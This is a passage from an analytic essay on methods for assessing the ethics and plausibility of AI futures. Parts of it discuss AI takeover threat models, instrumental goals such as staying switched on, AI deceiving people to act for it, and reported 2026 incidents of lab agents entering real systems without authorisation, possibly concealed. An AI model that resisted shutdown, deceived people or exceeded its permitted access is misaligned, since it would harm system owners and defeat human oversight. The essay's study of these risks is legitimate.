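Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality*, developed a way of building scenarios that include soft impacts. They distinguish morality, the mostly unspoken beliefs and routines of a community, from ethics, which begins when someone questions them. New technologies often provoke the questioning. Simone Arnaldi (2018), who extended the method in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, sets out its three steps:

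1. **Sketch the moral landscape.** The scenario builders describe the technology and the beliefs, practices and rules that it might disturb, along with their history. For drugs that improve performance at work, for instance, they might look at how sport has dealt with doping.
2. **Generate the controversies.** They list what supporters promise, what critics would object, and how each side would reply.
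3. **Work out how the controversies might settle.** They judge which resolution is most plausible. People might change the technology to meet the objection, pass new rules, or come to see the matter differently.

The settlement then becomes the moral landscape for another round, set further in the future. If two settlements seem plausible, the story can branch. Boenink and her co-authors applied the method to medical experiments on human beings, in a scenario set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. The same three researchers also wrote a scenario study of screening for genetic susceptibility to common diseases.

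The second step is easier than it sounds, because the same arguments recur in debates about new technologies. Swierstra and Arie Rip collected them in 2007. Critics say that the technology will not work as promised, that it will cause harm or violate rights, that its benefits will go to the wrong people, or that it will spoil some part of a good life. Other recurring arguments are that the change is inevitable and that it corrupts us. Starting from these patterns also restrains the writer's imagination, which helps defend the scenarios against the charge of idle speculation.

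Arnaldi adds that any settlement has to include some arrangement for who is responsible for what, and he distinguishes four. In the first, a court finds the person at fault and punishes them. In the second, insurance compensates the victim, whoever was to blame. In the third, precaution, people hold back because they cannot rule out serious harm. In the fourth, developers, users and others share responsibility from the start for steering the technology towards what society needs. Scenario builders write one version of the story for each arrangement, then combine the compatible elements.

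He tried this with students in Padua in 2017. Their main character is Frans, a 45-year-old Dutch financial analyst with a mortgage, whose boss tells him to get a brain implant or be replaced by a computer. In the fault version, manufacturers of unsafe implants pay large fines, and some workers sue employers who make them work longer than the product guidelines allow. In the risk version, the manufacturers' insurance pays for malfunctions, though Frans points out that his brain may still be injured. Both versions end with him taking the implant because he needs the job. Neither arrangement removes this pressure on him, which people debating the safety of implants could easily miss.

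### Brey's anticipatory technology ethics

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, objects that techno-moral scenarios describe the moral debates people are likely to have rather than the issues that ought to concern them. The public may never debate an important issue because the technology is too complex or opaque for them to notice it. A fierce debate may also rest on a misunderstanding. The objection is serious for AI. For example, if an assistant slightly favoured its maker's interests in millions of conversations, no user would see enough of them to start a controversy.

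Brey also criticizes two other methods. In ethical technology assessment, which Palm and Hansson proposed in 2006, the assessor repeatedly checks a developing technology against a list of nine issues and reports back to its designers. Brey finds the instructions vague and notes that the list omits autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice. ETICA, a project on emerging information technologies, collected ethical issues from government, academic and company texts, ranked the issues and made recommendations to policymakers. Brey calls it possibly the most elaborate approach up to then, but objects that few of the texts used proper methods for studying the future, that the project did too little to check their predictions, and that it mostly discussed general properties of a technology instead of particular uses.

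His own method, anticipatory technology ethics, looks for issues at three levels:

- **Technology.** Some issues arise in nearly every use. Nuclear power produces radioactive waste however engineers build the reactor. With today's AI, even the developers cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers.
- **Artefact.** Others belong to a type of product, such as an AI companion that its makers have designed to keep the user talking.
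- **Application.** Others depend on who uses the product and for what. The same companion may do a commuter no harm, but a nursing home might use it as an excuse to cut visits.

Specific issues can matter more than general ones. Brey thinks that the problems of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, for example, probably matter more than any fundamental problem with nuclear technology itself. He would ask engineers about the technology level, but for the other two levels he relies on forecasting studies and on panels that include historians, sociologists and marketing experts.

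The ethical analysis then has two stages. In the identification stage, the analyst defines a value by the real-world conditions that would fulfil or frustrate it. For example, if privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself, the analyst asks whether people in the scenario have that control. Brey offers a checklist with four headings: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. No checklist is complete (most omit the claim that advanced robots should have rights), so he also recommends searching the literature and consulting stakeholders and one's own intuitions. In the evaluation stage, the analyst asks how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant, and which other values it conflicts with.

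In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) describe using Brey's method in TechEthos, an EU-funded project on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and virtual or augmented reality. They found that it left methods for exploring the future too optional, relied mostly on experts, did not specify time horizons, and looked almost entirely for harms. They replaced "likely" futures with several contrasting plausible ones, and asked what different groups would find desirable as well as undesirable. They also studied the familiar stories through which people judge technology, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer", because people cannot always give reasons for their moral reactions.

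An overall assessment has to include benefits, just as the set of scenarios has to include good futures. Dropping likelihood helps only while an assessor is collecting issues, because an improbable catastrophe is still an issue. The final verdict has to take likelihood into account, since it would be absurd to treat that catastrophe as no less likely than an everyday annoyance.

Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, combined this revised version with public consultation and methods such as backcasting. Their most useful addition for an overall assessment is to also examine the consequences of *not* using a technology. Failing to remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance, may leave people and the environment worse off than removing it. Similarly, an assessment of AI in medicine should compare the issues raised by an automated diagnosis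 with those raised by a six-month wait for a human one. Bhalla and colleagues concede that nobody has yet tested their framework in industry, so its effectiveness is unknown.

### Stories by people outside the field

Most lists of AI's harms come from researchers, who review the literature or hold workshops with other experts. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked three other groups of EU residents to write short stories about how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. They received 156 stories and kept 119, after removing 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of AI authorship. News consumers wrote 35 of the remaining stories, content creators such as journalists and copywriters wrote 41, and people working in information technology wrote 43.

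One participant wrote about a man called Marcos, who tries to keep working as before until nobody calls him any more. Another described an illustrator who recognises his own drawing in an AI system's output. In a third story, a newsroom comes to value being first over being right. The researchers sorted such details into themes, including work, well-being, autonomy, legal rights and the quality of the media. All three groups wrote about job losses, inaccurate reporting and the difficulty of telling fact from fiction.

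No panel of AI ethicists wrote stories for comparison, so the study cannot show directly what such experts miss. The technology workers are the nearest comparison. According to the researchers' table of impacts, their stories did not raise addiction, mental harm, copyright or lost revenue, all of which news consumers raised, but they were the only group to raise freedom of expression. These differences are suggestive at best, because a theme can be absent by chance in a group of about 40 people and the table is not always consistent. For example, it lists a lack of regulation as raised only by technology workers, but includes a quote from a content creator who complains that legislation is lagging behind.

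The participants were also mostly white and well educated, with an average age of 30 to 35 in each group, and they were asked only for risks and negative impacts. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) covers desirable effects too. In it, 106 people in the United States wrote stories about personal chatbots with desirable or undesirable effects, and explained how those effects related to their own values. An assessor needs these explanations because a story about a lonely man and his chatbot could be written by someone who objects to the loneliness or by someone who objects to the chatbot.

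More recent work uses stories to examine policies. In 2025, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos presented "scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning" as a way to improve assessments of systemic risk. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) describes giving lay people a story about AI in the media and asking who in real life could prevent the harm in it. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used a language model to write 300-word stories about harms in the American news environment of 2029. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) had a model rewrite its story as if a law had passed, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles.

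Telling the same story with and without a law is a good way to find out which issues the law would change. But if a language model writes both versions, its output also determines whether the law works in the story, and it may present the law as effective without justification. Model-written stories may also be less varied. When Kieslich and colleagues screened their participants' stories for AI authorship, one clue was that ChatGPT's answers to the task often had a very similar structure.

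### A worked example: AI systems do most office work

Suppose one storyline for the second member of the set reads as follows. By 2040, AI systems in a rich European country do most office work, including accounting, drafting legal documents and handling insurance claims. Services are cheaper and people have more free time. The government taxes the companies that run the systems and pays every adult about what a clerk used to earn. A human still signs off on each important decision.

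This future looks excellent on income and health. To find other ethical issues, the assessor imagines people living in it. Irena, 52, used to settle disputed insurance claims and now approves 400 of an AI system's decisions in an eight-hour day. Her son Tomas, 23, has a law degree and has never had a job.

In today's offices, people gain respect as well as money from their work. Junior staff learn by doing the easy tasks. Someone whose claim is refused can demand an explanation from a person who could have decided differently. Employees can refuse an order they think is wrong, or tell a journalist about it.

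The first controversy is about work. Supporters promise freedom from dull work, and critics reply that people like Tomas have lost their place in society. When supporters point out that pensioners live well without jobs, critics answer that pensioners can look back on a working life. The second controversy is about fairness. The AI system treats similar cases alike, and its supporters say that Irena is there to catch mistakes. But with 400 decisions in eight hours, she has only 72 seconds for each, which is not enough time to read the file.

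Two social settlements are possible with the same incomes and technology. In one, people gradually stop tying respect to employment. Tomas coaches a football team and cares for his grandfather, and nobody asks him what he does for a living. The government abolishes the sign-off, and insurers pay into a fund that compensates anyone whose claim the system has wrongly refused. In the other, a job is still the mark of a successful adult, but few people have one, and the law holds Irena to blame for errors she had no time to find.

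Brey's checklist then brings up matters that none of the characters argue about. One of its entries is justice between rich and poor countries, and countries that used to sell office services abroad have lost that income without receiving any of the tax. The wider literature adds the possible interests of the AI systems. Comparing the scenario with a future without this change keeps the assessor from idealising the old office, where many people were bored and whose lawyers many clients could not afford. The list now looks like this:

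| Issue | Who is affected | Hard or soft | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper services, less dull work** | Nearly everyone in the country | Mostly hard | Promises, comparison with non-use |
| **Lost income abroad** | Workers in countries that sold office services | Hard | Checklist |
| **Loss of standing and purpose** | Former office workers, young people | Soft | Controversies |
| **Nobody who can explain a refusal** | People with claims | Soft | Moral landscape |
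| **Blame without real control** | People in Irena's position | Both | Settlements |
| **Juniors no longer learn the work** | Everyone, if the systems fail | Both | Moral landscape |
| **No staff to refuse or expose a wrong order** | All citizens | Soft | Moral landscape |
| **Possible interests of AI systems** | The systems, if they have any | Disputed | Ethics literature |

The seventh row may be the most important. A government or company that no longer needs thousands of people to carry out its orders has lost a check on its power. The second scenario could therefore turn into the third, in which a small group keeps most of the power and wealth, though nothing in the original storyline suggested this.

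### From a list of issues to a verdict

This work has produced eight entries for one scenario, and perhaps 48 for the whole set, but it has not answered whether fast development is right. The methods themselves offer little help with that question. Arnaldi states that his approach describes moral change without judging it. The six steps of Umbrello and colleagues end with questions for designers. Brey and the ETICA project both include an evaluation stage, but neither offers a way to weigh the loss of a career against cheaper legal help, or to combine the results from several scenarios.

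A list can even make the overall assessment less accurate, because a future with twelve small problems looks worse on paper than one with a single disaster. The same harm can also appear twice under different names. Kieslich and colleagues' table of impacts has separate entries for "job loss" and "unemployment". That is harmless in a survey of people's concerns, but an assessor who scored both would count much of the harm twice.

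Any verdict depends on a list of issues, even if nobody has written it down. Suppose an assessor looks only at income and health, and scores the office scenario at 80 under fast development and 70 under slow development. Now suppose that the loss of standing and of accountability lowers the score by 25 points if the change takes three years, but by only 10 if it takes twenty and people have time to adapt. The scores become 55 and 60, so slow development now scores higher. These numbers are invented, but leaving out the soft impacts would have amounted to scoring them at zero.

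For this reply to work, the assessor has to prepare the list for weighing by merging entries that describe the same harm and noting how many people each one affects, how badly, and under which options. The assessor should separately mark any entry that someone might regard as the violation of a right, such as punishing Irena for errors she could not have found, because a larger benefit elsewhere may not make up for it. Entries that are the same under every option can be left out of the comparison. If AI systems will take over most office work whatever the government decides, Tomas's missing career counts equally against every option, and the choice depends on what the government can still change, such as whether someone has the time and authority to reconsider a refused claim.

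## Deciding which scenarios to take seriously

A scenario claims only that something could happen, and a competent writer can turn almost anything conceivable into one. Stories about an overworked insurance clerk, the extermination of humanity and a world in which nobody grows old can all be convincing. An assessor therefore needs criteria for deciding which scenarios to give weight to. The criteria must be strict enough that the most extreme scenario doesn't determine the assessment, but not so strict that they exclude everything unprecedented, because much of what advanced AI might bring is unprecedented.

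The filter applies more to the stories that illustrate each scenario than to the scenarios themselves. The six scenarios built earlier cover every possibility, so one of them must come true, and an assessor cannot dismiss them all as speculation. But the stories may rest on good evidence or on none.

### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

The best-known argument for a strict filter comes from debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to a pattern of reasoning he calls the "if and then" syndrome. People who reason this way start with a technology that might be possible, then claim that one of its consequences demands attention now, no longer treating the technology as hypothetical.

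His clearest example is life extension. It is legitimate to say that *if* people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. Dropping the condition turns a statement that required no action into a demand to support the research, however remote its chance of success.

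Extrapolating from past progress can make people forget that a scenario is hypothetical. In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. The draft minutes of one workshop projected that, at a similar rate of progress, the interfaces might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that nobody had shown that progress in spelling out letters by concentrating leads towards communicating thoughts. People can also forget that a scenario is hypothetical when they confuse physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) with technical possibility (what humans can build).

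Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource, which people should not waste on incredible futures while real developments need attention. He contrasts these debates with the one on climate change. In that debate, people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of living under water.

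Nordmann criticizes Bostrom's remark that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false. He reads this as an inference from "nobody can be sure it is impossible" to "everyone must take it seriously", and calls human-level AI something that "remains incredible". Nordmann is right that ignorance does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom also makes a weaker point, that assuming a future without such AI requires reasons too. Considering only what seemed credible in 2007 would have excluded the whole subject of human-level AI, yet by late 2025 the experts behind the OECD's scenarios could not rule out AI that matches humans in cognitive tasks by 2030.

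### Is speculation a waste of attention?

Critics replied that if ethicists avoided speculation, research would have to proceed without ethical guidance. The Collingridge dilemma makes this worse, because by the time an issue is certain, it may be too late to change course. The critics also pointed out that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it is bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. On this view, ethicists should care much more about how much good their thinking does than about whether its subject is speculative.

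Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, adds that speculation can reveal values people would otherwise overlook, open up new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. This is a good reason to consider even improbable stories when searching for moral issues, but a weaker reason to let them influence a verdict.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, accepts that large parts of nanoethics would be misguided if the criticism were correct. He responds by distinguishing exploratory philosophy from applied ethics. Thinking about distant futures is exploratory philosophy, which can clarify concepts and prepare people for later debates. Applied ethics is meant to guide action, so anyone who wants to use a vision of the future in it must first examine how much of that vision rests on knowledge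 and how much on assumption.

Whether concern is scarce is an empirical question, and there is a little evidence from AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, discusses the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. It must do so if total attention is fixed, but interest in one danger may also make people more interested in AI's effects generally. Häggström cites an analysis by Grunewald (not the philosopher Grunwald), who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023, after two open letters had put extinction in the headlines. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing the problems of AI ethics. Grunewald's analysis cannot separate the letters' effect from that of other events that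 year, and Häggström calls neither study conclusive. Still, the studies give some reason to doubt that time spent on a distant danger always takes attention away from a present one.

None of these replies justifies treating a hypothetical scenario as a certainty. Someone with good reasons to think about a remote possibility should still explain how remote it is.

### Arguments from mere possibility

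The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who helped devise the nine-issue checklist discussed earlier, has examined what he calls arguments from mere possibility. They have the form "doing A could lead to B, B would be terrible, so nobody should do A", with no account of how A would lead to B. With a little imagination, anyone can produce such an argument against any action, including doing nothing.

Hansson's remedy is to look for an equally well-founded counterpart. For example, A might also lead to a great benefit or prevent B, or *not* doing A might lead to something equally terrible. If such a counterpart exists and nothing distinguishes it from the original, neither should influence the decision.

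Suppose someone opposes a new variety of wheat because it might cause a disease in fifty years, in some way that nobody understands. It might also prevent one in some equally unknown way, so the two possibilities cancel out. If researchers then discover that the wheat contains a protein very similar to a known allergen, the possibilities no longer cancel out, because there is now a mechanism for the harm and none for the benefit.

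Even without a known mechanism, some features can justify extra caution. Hansson considers whether a process is new, whether its effects would be limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system. When people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years, so the process was not new in the way that mattered. Superintelligence, by contrast, would be new, its effects could spread everywhere, and it would interfere with the economy and politics of every country. These features are reasons to investigate more carefully, but they apply to promised benefits as well as feared harms, so an assessor can't use them to decide which to expect.

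The method depends on judging honestly what counts as "equally well founded". People easily find counterparts to claims they dislike but forget to look for counterparts to their own.

### What is possible and what nobody has ruled out

"It is possible that AI will end ageing" can mean that someone has shown how it could happen, or merely that nobody has shown that it couldn't. Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science, has built an approach to uncertain futures on this difference. He compares each claim about the future with everything people already know. The result is one of three classes:

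| Class | What puts a claim there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Shown to be possible** | Someone has positively shown that it fits what people know | AI progress slows for several years, as it has before |
| **Not ruled out** | Nobody has shown that it fits, or that it conflicts | AI ends ageing |
| **Ruled out** | It conflicts with something people know | AI never improves on the systems of late 2025 |

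This check is stronger than the one for internal consistency, because a story can be free of contradictions and still conflict with physics or recent events. A detailed, fluent story does not help a claim reach the top class, and neither does a computer model that depends on assumptions its builders know to be false.

Most extreme scenarios are chains of several steps, and a chain may belong in a different class from its individual steps. Ruling out one necessary step rules out the whole chain, but showing that each step is possible does not show that they are all possible together. Even when a chain is ruled out, other routes may lead to the same ending. For example, showing that robots will remain clumsy would rule out a robot uprising, but not every way in which humans could lose control.

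An assessor then has to decide what to do with the middle class of claims, which nobody has shown to be possible or ruled out. A strict assessor would exclude them all. That works badly for extinction, because the most convincing proof that something can happen is that it has happened, and nobody would be left to use that proof after human extinction. A lenient assessor would keep them all, but the set would fill up with mere possibilities. A reasonable compromise is to keep a claim if a specific argument for it survives Hansson's search for counterparts, and to label it so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on it. The same rule has to apply to claims about hoped-for and feared outcomes.

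### Will it work, will people use it, and would it be good?

Ethicists who study expectations about new technologies have found that a promise usually combines three claims: that the technology will work, that people will use it in the way its promoters imagine, and that the result will be desirable. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Engineers can help judge whether an AI system could diagnose cancer from a scan. Finding out whether hospitals will rely on it requires studying doctors, insurers and patients. Whether it would be good if they did is a moral question that prediction can't settle.

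Nordmann's criticism mostly concerns the first claim. But a technology that works perfectly may stay in the laboratory because it is too expensive or nobody trusts it, and one that everyone uses may do harm as well as good. Checking only technical feasibility would therefore let through many implausible scenarios.

The second claim needs rephrasing when the scenario describes a harm. A cyberattack doesn't require its victims' consent, as a medical treatment does, so the question becomes whether the surrounding conditions would allow it: who has access to the systems, what defences exist, and who would notice in time. The third claim usually matters less, because few people dispute that an outcome such as human extinction would be bad.

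### Two extreme claims

Some people believe advanced AI will end human life, and others believe it will cure ageing and most disease. Many participants in the debate test the plausibility of only one of these extreme claims.

Häggström presents the case for the danger in three premises. It is possible to build a machine that far exceeds humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world. People could build one in the not-too-distant future. Unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put those first.

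For the first premise, Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and that it would be bizarre for that search to have found the best possible brain. In Nordmann's terms, this is an argument about physical possibility. The second premise concerns technical possibility. Häggström supports it with the rapid progress of AI systems and with shortened estimates from people in and around the leading laboratories, who may be well informed but have a stake in the matter.

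Häggström supports the third premise with two ideas about AI goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of making paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that an AI could know what humans consider wrong without caring about it. He concedes that this framework is not proven in the way a mathematical theorem is.

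The premises make a conflict between humans and AI a serious possibility, but to kill every human, the system would also have to escape correction, obtain the means to kill people everywhere, and overcome or evade every attempt to stop it. Häggström answers the objection that a language model has no body by saying that it could persuade or deceive humans into acting for it. His answer removes one obstacle but does not show that the remaining steps would succeed.

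The hopeful claim depends on versions of the same first two premises, with medical research in place of taking over the world. It also depends on the systems doing what people ask, which the third premise puts in doubt. Then a cure has to be biologically possible, trials have to confirm that it works, and patients have to get it. Trials are especially difficult for ageing. The direct way to test whether a treatment makes people live thirty years longer is to wait, and no amount of intelligence can shorten that wait. Researchers may find early signs in the blood that predict a longer life, but they would still have to show that those signs are reliable.

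| | AI ends human life | AI cures ageing and most disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearest precedent** | Humans have wiped out other species | Medicine has eradicated smallpox, but nobody has halted human ageing |
| **What AI must be able to do** | Outwit and overpower people | Far outperform medical researchers |
| **What its goals must be** | In conflict with human survival | What people want them to be |
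| **What else has to happen** | Every defence fails | Biology permits it, trials succeed, and patients get the treatment |
| **Class** | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

Both claims belong in the middle class, and there is a specific argument for each. Anyone who dismisses extinction as science fiction but wants to hurry AI development because they expect it to end death accepts a premise in one case and rejects it in the other. The same is true of anyone who thinks a superintelligence could defeat every army on Earth but doubts it could cure Alzheimer's.

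One important difference is that the hopeful claim includes smaller benefits that would be valuable on their own. An AI system that helps to cure a single disease does not need superhuman abilities, and its benefits do not depend on a cure for ageing. Harms short of extinction can also be considered separately, but extinction cannot be broken into smaller parts. When an assessor moves a modest version of either claim into the top class, the extreme version has to stay where it is until there is separate evidence for it.

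Calling a scenario "science fiction" does not help in deciding whether to take it seriously. Häggström notes that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, as smartphones would have in 1980, so the label cannot rule a scenario out. It does not support a scenario either, since many other things that sounded like science fiction in 1920 still do.

### What critics find in the arguments about extinction

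Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what 81 peer-reviewed articles assume about existential risks from AI. They found the articles by searching two large databases in September 2024. They asked how the articles define AI, how they treat time and probability, and what social and material conditions they consider.

Many of the articles linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Many also moved from "AI" to "artificial general intelligence" without defining the latter. Calculations of when disaster would strike, or how likely it was, were common, and the reviewers think they made guesses look precise. Almost none of the articles discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political conditions. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues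 that growth in AI capabilities will run into resource limits and the laws of physics.

From this, Bareis and colleagues built a list of questions for any scenario in which AI escapes human control:

- Does the evidence of progress come only from games and benchmarks?
- Does the argument depend on consciousness or other speculative properties?
- Does it treat growth in capability as inevitable?
- Does it mention ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
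- Do the people making it have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

These questions are useful, but a bad answer to one does not always weaken a scenario. Häggström's premises concern a machine's abilities and goals, so doubts about whether it would be conscious do not weaken them. His summary is more vulnerable to the question about infrastructure, since it includes little about who would supply the chips and electricity, or whether governments could cut them off. But leaving a condition out of an article does not show that the condition will fail.

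Asking about interests can also mislead. Bareis and colleagues list the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose political ties helped to bring existential risk into American policymaking, but Häggström places him in the opposite camp, among people who fear that excessive concern about safety will slow AI down. Talk of extinction may help an AI company by making its product sound powerful, or hurt it by inviting regulation. The company's motives are a reason to check its claims independently, but the check may still support them.

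Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", a term for problems that would be nice to have compared with those of the present, than as plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence shows only that many published arguments are poor. Their sample excludes books, blogs and commentaries, where they report that much of the debate takes place, and a claim may be true even if some arguments for it are bad. An assessor should test the best available version of the argument, wherever it appears.

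*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, criticises both optimists and pessimists. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. Once people assume that superintelligence is coming, they ask only how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This mistake would invalidate an overall assessment, because it treats a choice as a given.

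Their doubts about promised benefits rest on the same reasoning. Some technology leaders expect AI to make fusion power possible and so solve the environmental problems that AI worsens. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if fusion does not arrive in time, or if it solves the energy problem but not the water shortage. A promised benefit, like a feared disaster, can make present harms look unimportant even if no one has shown that it will happen.

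They also describe a slower route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity can then no longer deal with threats to its existence. They call this about as plausible as a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals. They suspect a bias against such slow routes, but admit that this still needs empirical research. By the standards applied here, the whole sequence also belongs in the middle class, although several of its steps have historical precedents. It belongs among the stories for the fifth member of the set, in which humans have lost control and most people are dead or far worse off, provided that AI drives the decline.

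### How new evidence moves a scenario

In 2026, several AI laboratories reported that their agents had reached real computer systems without authorisation. Before then, the claim that a developer's own agent would do this outside a simulation could still have belonged in the middle class. It now belongs in the top class because it has happened. The cases came from more than one laboratory, so a peculiarity of one company's methods is unlikely to explain them.

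The reports do not give the extinction scenario the same support. Entering a system without permission is one early step in that scenario. An agent may do so because it is pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, because someone set its limits badly, or because it has a lasting goal of its own, and we cannot tell which from the access alone. The access also does not show that an agent could survive for long once people tried to remove it, or that it could gain control of anything on which human life depends. The laboratories discovered and reported these incidents, but they could not have reported any that an agent successfully concealed, so the known cases cannot show that developers notice every one.

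The same evidence bears on the sceptics' premises, and some do better than others.

When developers connect a language model to tools, its text becomes commands that computers carry out. The agents in these reports needed neither a robot body nor a human accomplice, so we can no longer dismiss the danger on the grounds that language models only produce text.

The objection that the evidence comes from games and benchmarks is still fair against inferring general intelligence from a test score, but it does not apply to unauthorised access to a real system, which happens outside any closed game.

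AI does not have to become conscious to cause this kind of harm. Nobody had to settle whether the agents were conscious to establish what they did.

**"Progress will run into limits."** This premise is false if it means that progress had already stopped, because AI systems continued to improve in 2026. Thorstad, more carefully, doubts that growth can continue at an exponential or faster rate until machines surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice. Another year of improvement is compatible with both his doubt and the opposite view, so the claim about limits stays in the middle class.

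A sceptic can still hold the last of these premises if the first is refuted, so an assessor should update each one separately instead of declaring one side of the debate the winner. It also helps to write down in advance which findings would make a scenario more or less credible. Extinction would become much more credible if investigators found systems that kept a hidden goal across many unrelated tasks and repeatedly restored themselves after people had removed them. It would become less credible if a method reliably revealed a system's goals before release. A treatment that measurably slowed ageing in people would strengthen the case for a cure for ageing, while a long run of treatments that succeeded in mice and failed in people would weaken it.

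## Giving the scenarios probabilities

Scenarios that deserve attention still need different weights, because a 1% chance that humans lose control of AI and most people die would justify different policies from a 30% chance. A scenario's weight is usually its probability, but some people who build scenarios refuse to provide probabilities. The best-known argument about whether they are right comes from climate research.

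### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios of how greenhouse gas emissions might develop by 2100. It called them equally sound and gave none a probability. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He warned that if the experts who built the scenarios gave no likelihoods, people who knew less would make up their own.

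Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but the world economy runs only once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make. Others who share this view worry that policymakers who see a probability will plan for the most likely future and ignore the rest.

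The history of a later scenario supports Schneider. RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. It leads to warming of roughly 5°C by 2100, and it came without a probability. Modellers had a good reason to use it, since strong warming stands out from natural variation. But many studies, and then journalists and policymakers, labelled it "business as usual", and readers took it for the future that would arrive unless governments acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that an unlikely high-risk case had become the expected one, even though it required a fivefold increase in coal use. In its next major report, the IPCC considered such high emissions unlikely, given recent developments in energy.

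Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities for their four classes of AI progress, so one reader may treat "progress continues" as the default and another may give each class 25%.

Probabilities can also express how confident someone is, and Grubler and Nakicenovic's point about repeated measurements does not rule these out. A person who gives a scenario 10% is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The point about choices is stronger, because a government deciding how much to emit cannot use a single probability of high emissions. The answer is to state a separate probability for each option.

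The research project AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on survey methods that policy decisions already rely on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. An assessor who rushes a technology has implicitly given its dangers a low weight. Some decision rules need no probabilities, but anyone who uses probabilities should state them so that others can criticise them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

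AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In one question, respondents divide 100% among five classes of long-run impact, with human extinction given as an example of "extremely bad". The classes are much like those in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the older survey discussed at the start, whose respondents gave the two bad classes a combined probability of about one in three.

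In the 2023 edition of AI Impacts' survey, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of its 2,778 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Counting only optimists and pessimists would miss this overlap, so an assessor should use the whole distribution.

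The project collected answers for its newest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake.

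The survey also asks directly for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest edition, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts asks the question in three versions, one limited to the next hundred years. Across all three, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

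Researchers' median estimate of the risk has doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean has risen much less, from 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% chose 10% or more, depending on the question.

These answers cannot be used directly as probabilities for the six scenarios. "Severe disempowerment" could include both the fourth scenario, in which humans have lost control but most people live well, and the fifth, in which most are dead or far worse off. The question also sets no date, while the scenarios describe the world in 2045.

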